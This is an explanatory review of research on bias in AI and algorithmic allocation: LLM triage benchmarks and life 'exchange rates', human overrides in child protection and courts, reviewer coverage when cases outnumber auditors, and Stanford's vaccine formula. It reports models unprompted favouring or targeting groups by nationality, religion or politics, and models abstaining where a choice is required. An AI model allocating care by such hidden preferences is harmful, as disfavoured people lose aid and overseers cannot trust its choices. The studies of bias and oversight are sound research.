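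In a scenario from White Circle's *Factory Robot*, an industrial robot can push three of four workers clear of an explosion. If the choice were random, each would die 25% of the time. The models left Russian workers to die about 34% of the time, which is 36% more often than chance. White Circle also describes Nigerians as 39% "more likely to survive", which can't be literally true because a random choice would already give them a 75% chance of survival. It presumably means the models left them to die 39% less often than chance, or about 15% of the time.

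Across all the scenarios, the models tended to spare Jewish people and to target atheists, Scientologists and Satanists. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were slightly more likely to target Americans than Chinese people. People without a phone did much worse than people with a phone of any brand. The models refused less often when the researchers required a fixed answer format.

White Circle reports significant bias in all 15 models it tested. With more than 1.35 million answers, even a tiny preference would be statistically significant, so the size of the preferences matters more. Some of the most striking figures are extrapolations. For example, the company says the model Qwen3 235B is "10× more likely to kill" a person who is Russian, Satanist, obese, far-right and without a phone, among other things. It calculated that figure from the effects of separate traits and did not test them together.

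*Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch* (2026) adapts the design to teams of models.

### How many lives for one?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, went further and estimated exchange rates between lives. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order of the options, so a model that always picked A would count as indifferent. From these choices they calculated a score, or *utility*, for each outcome. For a number of lives *N* in a given country, they fitted the curve

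*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *a* reflects how much the number of lives matters and *b* reflects how much the model favours that country. Setting the curves for two countries equal gives the exchange rate. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life.

Because of the logarithm, even a modest preference can produce an exchange rate this large. If *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan, the exchange rate is about ten to one, because ln 10 is roughly 2.3. If *a* is only 0.5, the same difference in *b* produces a rate of about 100 to one. A high exchange rate can therefore mean that the model strongly prefers one country, or that it barely responds to the number of people who die. These are different faults, and either would be serious in an allocation system.

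Mazeika and colleagues also tested the models on 150 US policy proposals and found that their political preferences clustered together, mostly on the left. Arctotherium (2025), in *New Data Reveals Political Bias in LLMs*, then applied the exchange-rate method to newer models and to people's political affiliations. Arctotherium found that most models valued the lives of environmentalists and socialists above those of capitalists. Arctotherium is an independent blogger writing for an openly opinionated outlet, but used the same method as the original study, with the same weaknesses.

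KillBench also found preferences among the 12 political positions it included. The model Command A, for example, was most protective of social democrats. These tests measure preferences that models show without being told to favour anyone, so they don't test whether a model would obey an official who told it to favour one party.

### When the model may answer "equal"

Critics object that forcing a model to choose can create the preference a test is meant to measure. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in different countries. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but consistently rated the lives as equal when the scale included a neutral midpoint.

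Other models also tend to avoid choosing when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked about their preferences, and they did so 48% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. These answers suggest that the models may not have firm views about whose life is worth more.

A hospital with one ventilator and two patients can't act on an answer of "equal". If it needs a name, it will get whichever one the model produces when forced to choose. An indifferent model should pick each person equally often, and in KillBench the models did not. Even a very weak preference can decide every tie the same way, in which case the losers would always come from the same group.

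Training a model to decline such questions may not remove the problem. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr compared 30 models and found that training them to follow instructions mainly taught them to abstain, while small models could become less fair when forced to choose. It would be better for the model to report a tie and for ordinary software to draw lots. This would also be easier to check, since the model could not label a non-random choice as random.

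### When cases differ in need

Real patients are rarely identical, so matched-pair tests overstate how often a trait would decide the outcome. Suppose one decision in ten is between four people with equal need, and the model chooses the person from a disfavoured group to go without 34% of the time instead of 25%. If the model decides the other nine by need alone, that person's overall risk of going without rises by 0.9 percentage points.

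But ties and near-ties may be common in a shortage. Triage systems often have only five levels, and points tables give many patients the same total. The cut-off also tends to fall among the doubtful cases. If a dispatch centre has 50 cars and 100 calls, of which 30 are clear emergencies, those 30 get a car whoever is involved. The other 20 cars go to some of the 70 remaining callers, and Guey and colleagues found bias in calls like these. An average over all calls would understate the bias for people near the cut-off.

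None of these tests measures how much extra need would outweigh the bias against a trait. Researchers could measure this by giving the disfavoured person slightly worse symptoms and increasing the difference until the model put that person first. If one extra point of medical urgency were enough, the bias would only break ties, but if it took a whole triage level, the bias would cause deaths even when the cases were clearly different.

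Models also have trouble ranking people who do differ. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, gave three models pairs of real cases, some of people needing homelessness services and others of emergency patients, and asked who should come first. Sometimes a model put Ann before Ben, Ben before Carl and Carl before Ann, which no ranking can satisfy. For a long list, the study's measure of consistency is approximately

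1 − 4 × (share of trios that form such a circle).

Choosing by coin toss would produce circular preferences in a quarter of trios and score 0, while a perfectly consistent model would score 1. Llama's preferences were circular least often, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. A hospital would want both. As Pokharel and colleagues point out, a perfectly consistent model can still be biased, so this check can't replace a matched-pair test.

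Real records also contain indirect clues. A triage note may not mention that a patient is poor but may mention a shelter or a missed appointment. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) cites research showing that such clues can trigger bias even after explicit identifiers are removed. Deleting a patient's race is therefore not enough to prevent bias, and deleting other details, such as sex or homelessness, may remove medically relevant information.

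Most of these tests also use a single question and answer, but a nurse might disagree with the model or add information. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) compares a model's one-off answer about a medical allocation with its answers later in a conversation.

### Which models did researchers test?

Results for one version may not hold for the next, and most of the medical evidence concerns old models.

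| Study | Main versions tested |
|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | GPT-4o for the exchange rates between countries |
| Omar and colleagues | Nine models, including GPT-4o |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Nedos and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek v3.1 |
| Guey and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, DeepSeek V3.2 |
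| White Circle | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Several newer models have come out since White Circle published its results in April 2026, and none of the studies in the table covers them. These models may well be more accurate, but there is no good reason to assume they are fairer. In the police audit, the traits changed ratings by an average of 0.269 of a level for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.221 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The smallest average change was 0.033, for Llama 4 Maverick, one of the older models in the group.

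Guey and colleagues have published their calls and code, so a dispatch centre could itself run the same test on the version of the model it plans to buy, in the languages its callers speak, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

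## Does a human who can override the algorithm make allocation fairer?

Human override can make allocation fairer, but the power to override is not enough by itself. In the best field trial so far, child protection workers who could consult a risk score made better choices about which families to visit, and fewer children went to hospital with injuries. American judges are also free to ignore risk scores. In one large city, most judges did worse than the score when they overrode it, and in two states, judges' discretion sometimes widened the gap between Black and white defendants.

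These were real decisions, made with statistical models or points tables. None concerned disaster relief, where there is very little direct evidence on overrides.

### What a person can add, and what a person can spoil

People often have information that the model lacks. An aid worker can see that a family's house burned down yesterday, which won't show up in a model built on last year's survey. People can also pursue aims that the model leaves out, such as mercy towards the young.

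*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises two encouraging studies of child abuse hotlines. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates was 9% when call screeners combined a risk score with their own judgement, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone. In the other study, workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

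The first argument against override is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, gives the example of London police officers overseeing a live facial recognition system, who judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Lee, Alvero and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. If emergency staff behave the same way, they will be less likely to correct the decisions that most need it.

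Overriding the software more often does not necessarily reduce errors. Suppose it makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 80 are right. A supervisor who reverses 20 of them at random will, on average, correct 4 wrong recommendations and overturn 16 right ones, raising the number of errors from 20 to 32. Reversals reduce errors only if more than half of them are right, even though only a fifth of the recommendations are wrong.

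Overrides can be unfair as a group even when each one is correct. Suppose a formula wrongly rejects 20 hungry families in each of two villages. An aid officer who speaks the language of the first village restores 15 families there and only 3 in the second. All 18 overrides are right, and both villages are better off, but 5 hungry families are still left out in the first village and 17 in the second. An auditor who checked only whether each override was correct would miss this disparity.

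### A randomised trial in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers reviewed new reports of possible abuse or neglect and decided which families to investigate. The agency could not visit everyone, and teams sent an investigator in about 30% of cases. Roughly three-quarters of the discussions took less than 15 minutes.

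The tool scored each child from 1 to 20 to predict the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance of less than 0.5%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. Its designers fitted a regression model to about 500,000 past records, leaving out race, ethnicity and disability. Most of the model's predictive power came from the family's history with the agency. The score also left out the new allegation, which the team read aloud before looking at the score. Teams did not have to consult the score, but their notes show that they did in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

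The researchers randomly chose which households' scores the teams could see, and followed 4,681 children, named in 2,832 reports, through statewide hospital records. Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer injury admissions, about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

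A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment improved by 0.05 standard deviations, which narrowly meets the standard. All six moved in the right direction. The researchers had named the six in advance, but not the method of combining them. In an unplanned analysis, they also found that the share of children with the very worst scores on the index fell by 60%. Repeat reports and removals to foster care showed no clear change, although the trial was too small to conclude much about removals. These results are fairly good evidence that the tool helped children, but much weaker evidence of how much it helped.

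The workers investigated the same share of families as before, and no more of the high-scoring ones, so this result did not come from obeying the score. Instead, they chose different children from among those at the same level of risk. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. The teams' notes mentioned family structure and changes over time slightly more often, and nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, leaving them more attention for what was new. That explanation fits the results, but the evidence from the notes is thin.

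### Did the gaps between groups shrink?

The trial's results on fairness are less certain than those on children's health.

| Comparison | Estimate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income | Fell by about 50–80% with the score | No |
| Investigations of Black children with low scores | Fell to about the rate for other children | Yes, but from very few children |
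| Investigations of all Black children | Fell by 13 percentage points | Too imprecise to tell |
| Harm under workers with the score, compared with the score alone | Slightly lower | No |
| Investigations of Hispanic and low-income children under the score alone, compared with workers alone | Higher | Yes, in a simulation |

An earlier draft reported a highly significant reduction in the gaps in harm, but Grimon and Mills later traced that result to a software error. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other children with low scores. With it, the difference nearly vanished. But the trial included only 170 Black children, leaving a few dozen in each of the groups compared. The researchers found no sign that these children came to more harm as a result, but with so few of them, they could easily have missed a real increase.

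The last two rows of the table are estimates of what would have happened if the county had investigated only the 30% of children with the highest scores, which the law did not allow the researchers to try. If the workers' decision matched this rule, the researchers used the real outcome. If workers had investigated a child outside the top 30%, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without a visit, which favours the score. If workers had not visited a child in the top 30%, the researchers tried a range of guesses about how much good a visit would have done.

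Even with that generous assumption, the score alone did not beat workers who had the score, though the researchers could not show that it did worse. The paper claims that human and algorithm together outperform either one alone, but its evidence is therefore stronger for the comparison with unaided workers than for the comparison with the algorithm.

The score was also a rather weak benchmark. It predicted foster care, and a child with a high chance of foster care doesn't necessarily gain most from another visit, particularly if an investigator visited last month. The same difference between need and gain complicates the allocation of ventilators. A model trained to predict the benefit of a visit might have been harder to outperform.

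### How close is this to a disaster?

The Colorado teams had too few investigators, little time and incomplete facts, and a mistake could leave a child in danger. Emergency allocation has all of these features. The trial also measured harm with hospital records that the agency did not control, which is rare in research on aid or triage.

But these results may not apply to emergency aid. The county was richer than the national average and 92% white, and about 70% of the children had a family history on file. After an earthquake, the records may describe homes and jobs that no longer exist. Five trained people discussed each case, while relief staff may have to decide alone and with many more cases waiting. Families may also not want an investigation, so fewer visits to low-risk Black families look like a gain in fairness if their children stay safe. Fewer food parcels would be a loss for those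 families.

### Judges who depart from the score

In Kentucky, judges have long received a score for the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, the version in use from March 2011 counted 0 to 5 points as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. In June 2011 the state kept the same risk calculation but began recommending that judges not demand money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants.

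Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that decisions without money bail rose by about 50% in those two groups. But Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. The gap could therefore widen even if each judge treated Black and white defendants the same. In a revised version, Albright (2025) estimated the recommendation's own effect at 30–40% in borderline cases, after allowing for judges who had not looked at the scores before. The revision's abstract no longer mentions the racial gap, so that finding deserves some caution.

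Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative to prison or jail based on their scores got one.

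The study detected no statewide change in racial gaps, though it could not rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants. The gap grew in the courts that responded most to the score. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more lenient towards high-scoring white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score. Simulations suggest that the racial gap might also have widened slightly if judges had always followed the algorithm.

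The Virginia judges also used their discretion to protect young defendants, who reoffend more often but whom courts have traditionally considered less to blame. This leniency would count as a mistake if the only aim were to predict crime. After the scores were introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. According to the published version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), strict adherence would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for youth.

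*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures how well bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city override an algorithm's recommendations. It compares each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. On average, their discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

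Experts sometimes hardly react to a score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues gave university admissions officers a score for each of 19,545 applications, using one of two equally accurate models chosen at random each time. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, yet the more favourable score did not noticeably raise an applicant's chance of admission. This is reassuring for anyone worried that a person's fate might depend on which software an institution bought, but officers who hardly react to an arbitrary difference in scores may also overlook a useful warning.

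In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on courts and concluded that risk tools have so far had modest effects at most, and that there is little evidence on when overrides make decisions better or worse.

### When oversight becomes an excuse

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines that word precisely, and none of the 41 requires an agency to test, before using a tool, whether people can oversee it.

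Green's first objection is that most people can't oversee an algorithm effectively. Governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to spot its errors. The second objection is that ineffective oversight can still make a bad system look acceptable and move the blame for its mistakes onto junior employees.

After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. An aid agency whose formula misses half of the poorest families could similarly tell critics that field staff are free to add anyone left out, while giving those staff no spare places to offer.

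Green also points to a contradiction in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed a risk score in sentencing partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. A score that never changes a decision is useless, so a court that wants the tool's benefits has to accept that some people will get different sentences because of it.

Green would keep the human but require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing and show evidence that its staff can oversee it, starting with laboratory tests. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the algorithm before anyone used it. Agencies would have to complete these steps before an emergency, because there would be no time during one.

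The Colorado trial is good evidence against the first objection, because the workers there used an imperfect score well. It also casts doubt on one of Green's remedies, which is that if an algorithm ignores something essential, the agency should build it in or stop using the tool. The Colorado score ignored the allegation itself, which may have helped because everyone on the team knew they still had to judge it. But the trial supports the demand for testing. Virginia's judges and Colorado's social workers both had the final say, and nobody could have told from the written rules which group would use that power better.

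### What makes an override useful?

The best-supported condition for human override to help is that the person has relevant information the score lacks. Angelova and colleagues found that better and worse judges used the recorded facts in much the same way and overrode the algorithm about equally often, but differed in what else they considered. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and money, while the worse judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They detained more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. A triage officer who has just lost a patient might make the same kind of error.

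Workers also benefit from knowing what went into the score. Colorado trained its workers with examples, such as a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, a case the law requires the agency to investigate whatever the score. But the tool did not explain why a particular child scored, say, 17. Green cites several experiments in which explanations of individual results failed to improve decisions or made people trust wrong advice more. An emergency tool might therefore work better with a short list of what it leaves out than with a paragraph justifying each ranking.

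Discussion may be another reason for Colorado's success. Anyone who wanted a visit for a low-scoring family had to explain why to colleagues, and the team had to agree. Larger teams showed bigger gains in fairness on some measures, but the researchers did not assign team size at random or compare teams with people working alone. The order in which teams received information may matter too. Green reports that people can use an algorithm better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing its advice, and the Colorado teams at least heard the whole allegation first.

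People also need real authority to depart from the advice. Judges formally have that authority, but a recommendation changes the consequences they face for a mistake. Albright argues that a judge who follows one can share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants barely changed. The Colorado tool showed workers a number without a recommendation, so they had no official answer to blame or defy. A hospital that wants independent judgement from its triage officers might also leave out the recommendation, and should not discipline them for every override that ends badly.

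Feedback is the condition with the least evidence. None of these studies tested what people would gain from regularly learning how earlier cases turned out, though it seems obvious that this would help them override better. The Colorado workers could not see the hospital records, and the tool's benefits were about the same in each of the first three quarters of the trial, so the workers probably didn't improve through practice.

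### Judging an override when the outcome is hidden

Feedback on overrides is also hard to provide, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other decision. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime. If a doctor overrides the software and refuses a patient a ventilator, and the patient dies, nobody knows whether the ventilator would have saved them. If an aid officer adds a family to the list and the family is eating well a month later, the food may have helped, or the family may never have been hungry.

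Checking only the visible cases can be badly misleading. An officer who adds only the most desperate families will have a perfect record among those added, even if many other families went without aid.

A randomised trial avoids the problem by comparing whole groups. Grimon and Mills found that children did better on average when teams had the score, but they can't tell when the teams were right to depart from it.

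Angelova and colleagues used a different method, which relies on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. It estimates how many defendants below a certain risk score would misbehave if all of them were released. Suppose that when judges release 80% of this group, 10% of those released misbehave, and when judges release 90%, 11% do. Extending this trend to 100% gives 12%, which is the algorithm's misconduct rate if it releases everyone below the cut-off. If 70% of all defendants fall below the cut-off, the algorithm should be compared with a judge who releases 70% of defendants overall. If 14% of the people that judge releases misbehave, the judge's discretion has led to more misconduct than following the algorithm would have.

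A hospital could try something similar if the triage team each patient saw depended only on who happened to be on shift. It would need many cases, teams that differed in strictness, and agreement about the aim of triage. A team that gave priority to parents of young children would look incompetent if the hospital judged it only by the number of survivors.

Most relief operations will have none of this, but they can still check whether overrides are even-handed. They would need to record every override with a reason, then compare people from different groups who had similar scores, including those whose result nobody overrode. In the example of the two villages, this comparison would show 15 families restored in one and 3 in the other. The difference would not prove bias, because one village might have had more mistakes to correct, so someone would have to visit a sample of the families still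 off the list. The comparison would also miss unrecorded overrides, such as a relief crew skipping a house.

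## What happens to oversight when cases outnumber reviewers?

When decisions come faster than reviewers can check them, many wrong ones take effect unreviewed. Reviewers who hurry may also check less carefully, although the evidence is mixed and comes mostly from outside emergency work. The Colorado social workers who used a risk score well had a great advantage because they discussed every report that reached them.

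### The arithmetic of coverage

*Review coverage* is the share of an algorithm's decisions that a reviewer looks at. Suppose software makes 120 decisions an hour and two reviewers can check 20 each. They see 40, so coverage is one third. If 6% of decisions are biased and the reviewers catch 85% of the biased ones they see, the share they catch overall is

1/3 × 0.85 ≈ 28%.

The software makes about seven biased decisions each hour, and the two reviewers catch about two of them. With perfect judgement, they would still catch only 33%, while adding a third reviewer of the same quality would raise the share to 42.5%. If the software's workload doubled, the two reviewers would catch 14%.

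The two reviewers could instead cover every case by each reviewing 60 an hour rather than 20, which would cut the time per case from three minutes to one. They would then catch more biased decisions than before if they could still spot more than 28% of them in a one-minute review. But they would also see all 113 or so sound decisions, and if haste led them to reverse 5% of those, they would add nearly six new errors an hour.

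### A simulated disaster

In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, Arslan (2026) simulated the problem by having GPT-4o mini, a small and now old language model, allocate hospital beds after a disaster. Patients arrived in matched pairs whose members differed in a trait such as nationality, religion or brand of phone. In half of the 192 runs, a single call to the model assessed the patient, allocated the bed and audited the decision. In the other half, nine copies split the work, with four assessing patients, three allocating beds and two auditing the results.

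Splitting the work across a team did not make the decisions measurably fairer. The two patients in a pair got different outcomes in 6.9% of pairs with the single model and 6.1% with the team, out of 1,152 pairs each. The team's benefit was that its auditors raised more objections. The single model flagged well under 1% of its own decisions, while the separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on which of five rules they were checking. Those rates don't show how many of the objections were justified.

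In half of the team's runs, the auditors could do only one review per turn. Arslan later repeated these overloaded runs but had the auditors first check bed refusals and decisions whose written reasons mentioned a protected trait.

| | No limit on reviews | One review per turn | One review per turn, riskiest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 65.6% | 91.7% |
| Bias caught in reviewed cases | 81.6% | 85.7% | about 86% |
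| Bias caught in all cases | 81.6% | 56.2% | 79.2% |

The overloaded auditors missed more because they reviewed fewer cases. Reordering the queue restored most of the coverage without adding auditors. The improvement in the final row, from 56.2% to 79.2%, is less certain, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

The numbers are small: the percentages fit only 38, 32 and 24 biased pairs, so coverage of 65.6% means the auditors reviewed 21 of 32. Arslan also counts every difference within a pair as bias, but some differences may be due to chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same question and a bed may be free for one patient but taken when the other arrives.

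The result on judgement is an even weaker guide to human reviewers. Each audit was a separate call to the model, which doesn't tire or skim when other cases are waiting. The simulation limited how many cases the auditors saw but never rushed them, so a decline in their judgement would have been surprising.

### Do people check less carefully in a hurry?

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did rush people. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round, a ten-second countdown was running. The researchers measured reliance on the AI as

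reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|).

If an expert first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the expert's final answer is 30%, reliance is 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. A value of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means the expert adopted its answer. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

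It is much less clear that this did any harm. The AI's advice led experts to abandon a correct judgement in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. Those errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points instead of 19, but there were too few cases to support a firm conclusion. Overall, experts with the AI and a countdown were off by 12.2 points on average, while experts with neither were off by 13.6. Relying more on decent advice when time is short can be sensible, but an overseer's job is to notice when the advice is bad.

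Whether reviewers see the AI's advice before or after making their own judgment seems to matter too. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had members of the public solve logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. In the larger of two experiments, with 316 people, time pressure made participants follow wrong advice more often when they saw the advice before answering for themselves. In the smaller experiment, people who had worked under time pressure behaved much the same after the researchers removed it. If reviewers respond the same way, hasty habits formed during a surge in cases could continue after it ends.

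Emergency staff are used to deciding quickly, and two studies suggest that they may be more inclined to ignore a machine's advice than to follow it. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 emergency, surgical and critical care clinicians timed, simulated cases of injured children who might need a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. For 408 of the decisions, the display was set to end with a recommendation, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong a quarter of the time. Clinicians answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared in 134 of the 408. A wrong recommendation appeared in 71 decisions, and clinicians changed to a wrong answer after seeing it in only two.

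Clinicians were right more often with AI information and a recommendation than with no AI. But the recommendation can't account for the whole gain, because 64% of the answers they settled on before it was due were correct, compared with 56% at the same stage without AI. Every case was timed, so the experiment can't show the effect of the time limit.

The other study, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), tested software that analysed real emergency calls in Copenhagen and warned the dispatcher of possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw the warning in a random half of the suspected cases. They recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests with the warning and 90.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, and they were no faster. If the dispatchers who saw the warnings had acted on every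 one, they would have recognised the 22 arrests they missed and saved about 20 seconds on the others. But they had reason to be sceptical, because 82% of the warnings were false.

This evidence shows that weak checking can take opposite forms, so a manager can't assume a rushed reviewer will approve everything. However, it isn't direct evidence about people who review allocation decisions during a disaster.

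Weak checking is harder to detect than low coverage. An agency's review log can show that nobody opened two thirds of the cases, but it will show full coverage if reviewers open every case for ten seconds and press "approve". Recording how long each review took would help, as would planting a few known errors to see who finds them. Putting the queue in a better order would not help, because the reviewers still wouldn't really be reading the cases. *From 911 to Hospital (2026)*, a paper on AI in ambulance services, cites research in which people followed AI advice less blindly when they had enough time after receiving it. Telling reviewers to clear the backlog may therefore raise coverage but weaken the checking.

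### More alarms than anyone can answer

A crisis can also make the software less reliable, just when people have the least time to check it. Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan switched off the model's warnings in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID patient, because nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

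One possible cause is *dataset shift*, where a model becomes less accurate because new cases differ from those it was trained on. The model had not been trained on COVID patients and may have wrongly classified them as septic. The warnings could also have been accurate but useless because there were too many for nurses to answer. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave went on to need intensive care or die. Retraining the model would fix the false alarms but not the shortage of nurses.

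A newer version has not solved the problem in ordinary times either. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The model ranked patients fairly well, but most of its alarms were false, and its accuracy varied considerably between institutions.

When software flags more people than anyone can help, the shortage takes over from the rule. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, studied a planner who chooses a risk score above which people get help. The planner first finds the cut-off that minimises

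*α* × (share of high-risk people missed) + *β* × (share of low-risk people flagged) + *γ* × (gap between groups),

where the weights *α*, *β* and *γ* express how much each kind of failure matters. The planner then works out the lowest cut-off that the available resources allow, and uses whichever of the two is higher.

Suppose the ethical weights favour a cut-off of 30% risk, which 400 people exceed, but there is only enough help for 250. The cut-off then has to rise, perhaps to 45%, so that only 250 people qualify. If doubling the weight on fairness moves the preferred cut-off to 25% or 40%, the same 250 people still get help. The resource limit determined the cut-off in more than 80% of the configurations that Singh and colleagues tested. That figure depends on how scarce they made the resources, and the result applies to a single cut-off for everyone. Reserving ventilators or doses for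 a particular group would still change who gets them.

An agency may promise that a person will check every decision above a certain level of risk. But if the software flags 90 decisions an hour and staff can check only 40, the risk level in the written policy no longer determines which decisions get checked.

### Stanford's vaccine list

In December 2020, Stanford's hospital system used a formula to decide which staff would get the first 5,000 doses of COVID vaccine. The resulting list included seven of the more than 1,300 residents, the doctors in training who treated many of the hospital's COVID patients, according to NHPR's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020). It also included senior doctors who had worked from home since March.

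People wrote Stanford's vaccine distribution formula by hand. *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) explains that it did not use machine learning. Stanford declined to discuss the formula, but *MIT Technology Review* published a chart of its parts. According to GovTech's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, the formula gave points for age, for state health guidelines, and for a person's job and department, based on how common COVID was there and on test results.

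Residents rotate between units, so the hospital's data gave them no fixed "location". They said the formula therefore gave them zero points for location, and that they lost more points for being young (Palo Alto Online, 2020). The blank field had the same effect as proof that a resident had no exposure to COVID, although it contained no information about exposure. Some pandemic triage scores made the same mistake by counting a missing blood test as normal.

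The formula also muddled two risks: dying from COVID, which is more likely for older people, and catching it, which is more likely for people on COVID wards. Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley professor who studies bias in medical algorithms, reviewed the formula for the *San Francisco Chronicle* and thought it gave too much weight to the risk of serious illness and too little to the risk of infection. A 68-year-old doctor who sees patients by video scores highly for age, and also for a department that the doctor no longer enters.

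The residents' leaders wrote to the hospital on Thursday 17 December. They said they understood that someone had found the error on Tuesday and that the hospital had decided not to change the list. On Friday, about 100 residents and fellows protested at an event planned as a photo opportunity for the first vaccinations. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) reports that a hospital director told them the algorithm "clearly didn't work". The hospital's leaders apologised that day and admitted that they should have acted faster to correct the errors. This admission is consistent with the residents' account but doesn't confirm that anyone knew about the error on Tuesday.

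The process that replaced the formula was briefly worse organised. One resident, who waited 90 minutes, told the *Chronicle* that the hospital "turned into a free-for-all", with doses going to whoever queued first until Friday's supply ran out. Stanford vaccinated more than 2,000 workers by the end of the weekend and set up a new committee to oversee a plan that put staff in clinical settings first.

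The hospital had months to prepare, so the rush is a poor explanation for what went wrong. Nearby, the University of California, San Francisco had assembled a group of doctors, administrators and ethicists that autumn. The group gave everyone who worked in COVID units and emergency rooms, including cleaners, the same priority, and at least some of the first appointments were assigned by lottery. Just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated were nurses and residents. Kaiser Permanente, another large hospital system, never considered using a formula.

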